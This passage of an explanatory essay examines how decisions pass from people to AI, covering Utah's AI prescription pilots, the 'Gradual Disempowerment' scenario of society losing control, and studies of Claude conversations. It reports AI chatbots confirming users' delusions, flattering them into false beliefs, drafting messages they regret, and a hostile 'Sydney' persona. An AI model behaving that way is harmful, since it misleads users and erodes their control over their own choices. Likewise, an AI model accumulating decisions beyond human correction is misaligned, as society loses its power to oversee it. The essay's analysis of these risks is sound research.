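Doctors have objected that they have too little influence over these decisions. Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the board learned about the Doctronic pilot from news reports. Speaking for himself, he said its members were in effect told "you don't have a say in it". In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members wrote to the state to call for a halt. The Utah Department of Commerce replied a day later in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), promising to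 address their concerns. The board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the AI office, and some of its members helped develop the acne pilot.

The state has also tightened one of Doctronic's thresholds. At first, the AI could start renewing prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval after 250 checked renewals in total. Now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own, and the AI office still has to approve the change. Under the old rule, a group that accounted for a tenth of renewals might have advanced after 25 checks. Even 25 checks without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 11 percent. After 250, that upper limit falls to 1.2 percent. The AI office also removed two drugs from the list.

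So the plan itself has changed in response to feedback, in this case towards more caution. The consumer group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) to the overall shift from continuous to occasional human review. The state answers that programs advance on evidence, not on schedule. The plan is still based on the assumption that a successful program will need less review. It would be more neutral if the office had to decide at each stage whether to expand, maintain or reduce the program's authority.

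### Is it as easy to go back?

On paper, withdrawing authority from Utah's acne program is easier than extending it. To advance, the program needs weeks of good results and written approval. After a critical failure, a data breach or a severe side effect, the company has to notify regulators within 24 hours, and every prescription goes back to a doctor for approval. The office can also end the agreement at any time without giving a reason.

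Smaller retreats may be harder. The agreement allows the office's director to propose a change to the safety protocol, but every party, including the company, must sign it. The office can threaten to end the pilot if the company refuses, though it may hesitate to do so over a modest increase in the monthly sample. The published rules also set a rate of agreement for moving up, but none for moving back down. If agreement slipped from 96 to 92 percent without a severe injury, officials would have to decide at the time what to do.

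A return to full review also requires enough doctors. Suppose the program issues 5,000 prescriptions a month in the third stage and doctors read 10 percent of them, or 500. If the pilot went back to having two doctors review every prescription, doctors would have to do 10,000 reviews a month, 20 times as many. A company that hadn't kept enough doctors on call would have to turn most patients away. For acne patients, that is mainly an inconvenience, since they can usually wait or see another doctor.

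A breast cancer screening service that relied on AI could not easily stop using it. If the service employed just enough radiologists for the reduced workload and then lost confidence in the AI, its radiologists would have to do 79 percent more readings to go back to two readers for every scan. Radiologists are already in short supply, and those who had worked with the AI for years might be out of practice at reading without it.

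The service could prepare for this by continuing to send a random 5 percent of the lower-risk scans to a second reader. This would add about 4 percent to the number of readings at the trial's workload, and it would continue to provide some evidence about what second readers find. The evidence would build up slowly, because out of 100,000 women a year, about 4,400 would get the extra reading, and even at the trial's average rate only about seven of them would later develop an interval cancer.

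## Do many small transfers add up to a loss of control by society?

Utah can end its acne pilot at any time, and the state would run much as before. Withdrawing AI would be harder for a state that relied on it to raise taxes, run public services and keep order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a society could come to depend on AI this much through many small steps, each sensible for whoever takes it, and never be able to stop. In this scenario, people gradually lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, which the paper calls disempowerment, without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling.

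### Being needed as a source of power

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but also just by being needed. Shops stock coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because someone needs their work. Governments have reason to educate people who will pay taxes, and to avoid giving orders that soldiers might refuse. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, so those that ruined their own communities tended to die out. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that a state's need for its citizens protects them even more than elections do. They think we overlook this protection because every society so far has had it.

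Their next premise is that AI will reduce this need. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. AI might do nearly all mental work, including the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. Wages would then disappear, and so would most consumer spending unless governments redistributed income. A government could fund itself by taxing AI companies and keep order with software that carries out every command.

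Competition is thought to push everyone toward handing more decisions to AI. A company whose managers review each investment may lose to one that lets AI decide faster, and countries likewise fear falling behind each other. Expectations alone can start the process. If young people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer train for it, which gives employers more reason to automate it.

The last premise is that changes in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. When a government tries to protect people from economic changes, it can move the problem from the economy to the state. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and a government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they now depend on the government's payments, while the government no longer depends on their taxes. Companies can also spend their profits to influence laws and public opinion,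 as the tobacco industry did for decades.

Society can lose control without an obvious disaster. If an economy triples in size while workers' share of it falls from 60 to 20 percent, total wages stay the same. Workers can buy as much as before, but their spending influences a much smaller part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities.

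### Observations and forecasts

| Premise | What people have observed | What remains a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Pay for work has been about 60% of the US economy for over a century; governments that live on oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens | Institutions will stop serving people they do not need |
| AI reduces the need for people | AI has taken over particular tasks and decisions | AI will replace people in nearly all thinking work |
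| Competition rewards delegation | Companies and states invest in AI to get ahead of rivals | Those that keep people in charge will not survive |
| Changes in different areas reinforce one another | Industries have used money to shape laws and culture | Reinforcing effects will outweigh correcting ones |
| The loss is permanent | No society has gone through it | All of it |

The first premise has the best support, but the same evidence also gives a reason to doubt the argument. Workers' share of the economy has stayed steady, which shows how much employers have needed them, but also that a century of mechanisation did not reduce that need. The argument therefore depends on AI being different from earlier machines. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it is, because it can do a broader range of tasks, but we cannot confirm this from history.

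Oil states are the closest test of what happens when a government stops needing its people's taxes. Many are undemocratic, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that well-established institutions can survive when a government loses some of its dependence on its citizens, even if that dependence helped create them. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs their work, so it is only a partial test.

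Wages may not give much warning. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on economists' simulations, describe one path in which wages rise while AI makes the remaining workers more productive, then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore fit both this forecast and a much more hopeful one.

### Consequential work in Claude conversations

Data on how people use AI may offer some evidence of whether this process has begun. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that, according to Stanford University researchers, people delegated consequential tasks in over half of Claude conversations. The researchers wrote questions about the conversations, and an AI model answered them for each of 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai from two weeks in April and May. To protect privacy, they received only totals and summaries.

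Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. The model rated each task by how hard a mistake would be to undo, how many people would see it and how much damage it could do.

| Stakes | Example | Share of conversations with a ratable task |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Personal notes | 20% |
| Operational | A draft presentation for one's team | 24% |
| Consequential | An email to a client that needs careful wording | 44% |
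| High stakes | A contract that creates legal liability | 12% |

The last two rows add up to 56 percent, but that excludes the 34 percent of conversations in which the model found no task with clear stakes, such as casual chat. Anthropic's "over half" therefore applies only to the remaining conversations. As a share of all conversations, it is about 37 percent.

The ratings also describe the task, not who made the decisions. Asking Claude to correct a contract's grammar and asking it to choose the terms both count as high-stakes work. When the model separately rated who was leading, it classified 72 percent of conversations as led by the person with Claude assisting, and 18 percent as Claude working with little or no human input. People were also more careful when more was at stake. They used Claude's output unchanged in 21 percent of ephemeral tasks but 13 percent of high-stakes ones, and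 the high-stakes conversations were nearly twice as long.

People mainly reworked the output in 60 percent of conversations about consequential tasks, but in 52 percent of those about high-stakes tasks, the highest level on the scale. The share in which they mainly asked for explanations rose from 11 to 21 percent. Shao and colleagues describe this shift as closer scrutiny in one place and as a possible weakening of oversight in another. People may ask for an explanation to check an answer or because they cannot judge it, so the shift could be either.

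Someone can also lead a conversation without having real authority. A model might well have classed the analysts in the farming trial as leading, even though a coin flip settled most of their choices.

The researchers tested the classification only lightly. For each question, they compared the model's answers with their own on ten public conversations. The answers matched 56 percent of the time at first, and the researchers reworded the questions until all the answers matched on the same sample. This shows that the wording fits those examples, but not how well it fits the other quarter of a million conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that such categories are interpretations, not objective measurements.

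Most importantly for the wider argument, the sample left out business subscriptions and companies that build Claude into their own software, so a company that lets an AI approve its invoices all day would not appear in the data. It also left out coding agents, which Anthropic found in June make most decisions about how to carry out a task.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

A second study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looked for harm to users in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this study and *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the two papers define disempowerment differently. In *Who's in Charge?*, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own or their actions do not fit their values.

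Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could distort their beliefs by convincing them that the forest is worthless scrub, their values by pressuring them into putting jobs before nature, or their actions by drafting a public comment for them that misstates their position.

Transcripts seldom show what a person truly values, so the study mostly measured the potential for distortion. Severe potential to distort beliefs, such as by confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). Severe potential to distort values and severe potential to distort actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but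 under 1 percent of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message they had sent that Claude wrote. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, distorted actions in 0.018 percent, and distorted values in none. They consider these figures a likely lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

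Small percentages can still involve many people. If a service had 100 million conversations a day, and its users and model resembled Claude's, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs. But the ratings behind this estimate are rough. An AI model rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe, and it came within one level of human raters over 95 percent of the time. That is a loose standard, because a rater who always answered "mild" would also be within one level of everything except "severe".

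In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why. One possibility is that better models gave people fewer mistakes to complain about. If 30 of 1,000 rated conversations have this potential and 500 complaints about ordinary errors disappear, the share doubles from 3 to 6 percent even though the number of conversations with this potential is still 30.

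The ratings also suggest a possible reinforcing loop. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so a company that trained its models on such ratings might get more of these conversations. Sharma and colleagues tested one link in this loop using 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and a preference model, a program that scores responses during training. Choosing the responses that the model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. Training of this kind might therefore not start the loop, but it would not correct the problem either.

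Anthropic says in its summary of the study that people tended to rate these exchanges poorly once they had acted on them, but the full results are more mixed. Ratings were low when people regretted what they had done and above average when they had adopted a false belief and acted on it, so user ratings can correct only the mistakes that users notice.

Neither study measures power in society. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, even a prisoner can be situationally empowered if they understand their position and act on their values within it. Someone could lose their job, savings and vote and still have healthy conversations with an AI. Someone whom a chatbot has flattered into a false belief may still do work that an employer needs and have a vote that a politician wants. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much distortion of this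 kind.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest more relevant measures, such as AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of new laws, which could indicate whether people can still understand them. The share of corporate decisions would be hard to measure for the same reason as in the coding sessions, where transcripts could not show who had real authority.

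### Slow organisations and people who resist

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies despite their importance. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and reject treating it as something like a separate species.

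Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that advanced AI could transform society, but they expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. For example, a hospital with a better program still has to retrain staff, settle who is liable and wait for evidence. Kapoor and colleagues regard existing institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform. They also want society to become more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks.

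Slow change gives people time to notice a problem and lets some countries learn from others' mistakes. This argument less clearly answers Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario is already slow. People may find a slow change easier to stop, but they may also find it easier to ignore. Decisions about Dutch student grants passed from officials to software over decades without an open political debate about the result.

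The two sides' proposals for reform overlap. Kulveit and colleagues also want better democratic processes, human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on revenue from AI. They are more pessimistic about how long such measures would last, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it. They also say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping this loss of control.

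Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose out from a technology also organise against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. Many of the people AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese state controls companies more tightly.

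The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether the state, the economy and culture could keep one another in check, but they mostly explain how such checks fail. However, resistance does not always succeed, and Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If AI removes that need, people lose their means of resisting along with their jobs, so protest should be much more effective early in the process than late. Differences between countries help only if those that keep people in charge can compete with the rest, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least say.

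### From one office to a whole society

A society can hand many individual decisions to software without losing control. If software decided every loan in a country, voters could still elect a parliament that rewrote the lending laws. Decisions may also pass from many people to the few who run the systems, as in Robodebt. Kulveit and colleagues recognise that danger but are more concerned about power passing to AI itself. The distinction affects which remedies are available, because when people hold the power, voters can remove a minister and courts can restrain a company.

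Whether many small transfers add up to a loss of control by society depends partly on how similar the systems are. Suppose a town has five banks, and each bank's program refuses one good applicant in ten. If the programs make unrelated mistakes, all five banks will refuse only one good applicant in 100,000. If the banks use the same program, they will all refuse the same one in ten, and applying to another bank won't help.

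The evidence that AI systems resemble one another is mixed. Kulveit and colleagues report that "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023, was easy to reproduce in other companies' models, probably because those models had learned from text about it. Jedlička points to differences between systems, such as Chinese models that refuse politically sensitive questions and Grok, which its owner promotes as "anti-woke". Different systems could still shift power in the same direction if everyone who installs them has the same incentive.

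That incentive comes largely from competition, which rewards delegation only in some circumstances. At the car-parts retailer, merchants' overrides raised profits on new products, so a rival that abolished them would have earned less on those products. The danger is greatest where human review protects someone other than the company paying for it. If reviewing a loan costs a bank £50 and prevents £80 of harm, society gains £30. But if the bank would have borne only £30 of that harm and applicants the rest, the bank loses £20 on every review, and a competitor that stops reviewing can undercut it. A law that requires every bank to review loans properly removes this disadvantage. Nobody can pass such a law for all countries, so governments would have to negotiate an agreement.

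Accumulation also depends on how often decisions return to people. Suppose that each year a fraction *a* of the decisions still with people pass to machines, and a fraction *r* of those with machines return. The machines' share eventually settles at

*a*/(*a* + *r*).

The table assumes that people make every decision at the start.

| Pass to machines each year | Return to people each year | Machines' share after 10 years | Machines' share in the long run |
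|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 63% | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 10% | 91% |

Slower adoption only delays the outcome if the rate at which people take decisions back falls in the same proportion. The last two rows are almost identical after ten years, although one eventually leads to an even division and the other leaves people with a tenth of the decisions. Figures on how much people delegate, like those from Claude, would therefore be of little use for predicting where a society is heading without figures on how much people take back. Real rates would also change over time, and some decisions matter far more than others.

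In the cases where people regained control, they often had outside help, from a court in Robodebt and from aviation regulators after the 737 MAX crashes. These bodies did not depend on the system they were correcting. A society as a whole has nobody outside it to step in. If judges, inspectors and journalists all came to rely on the same few AI systems to find and assess problems, every local way to regain control could weaken at once. Jedlička's account of lock-in suggests how such reliance could persist even after people wanted to end it. Britain set its railway gauge by law in 1846, and once an industry has built its equipment and routines around a choice, changing it is expensive even if another would have been better.
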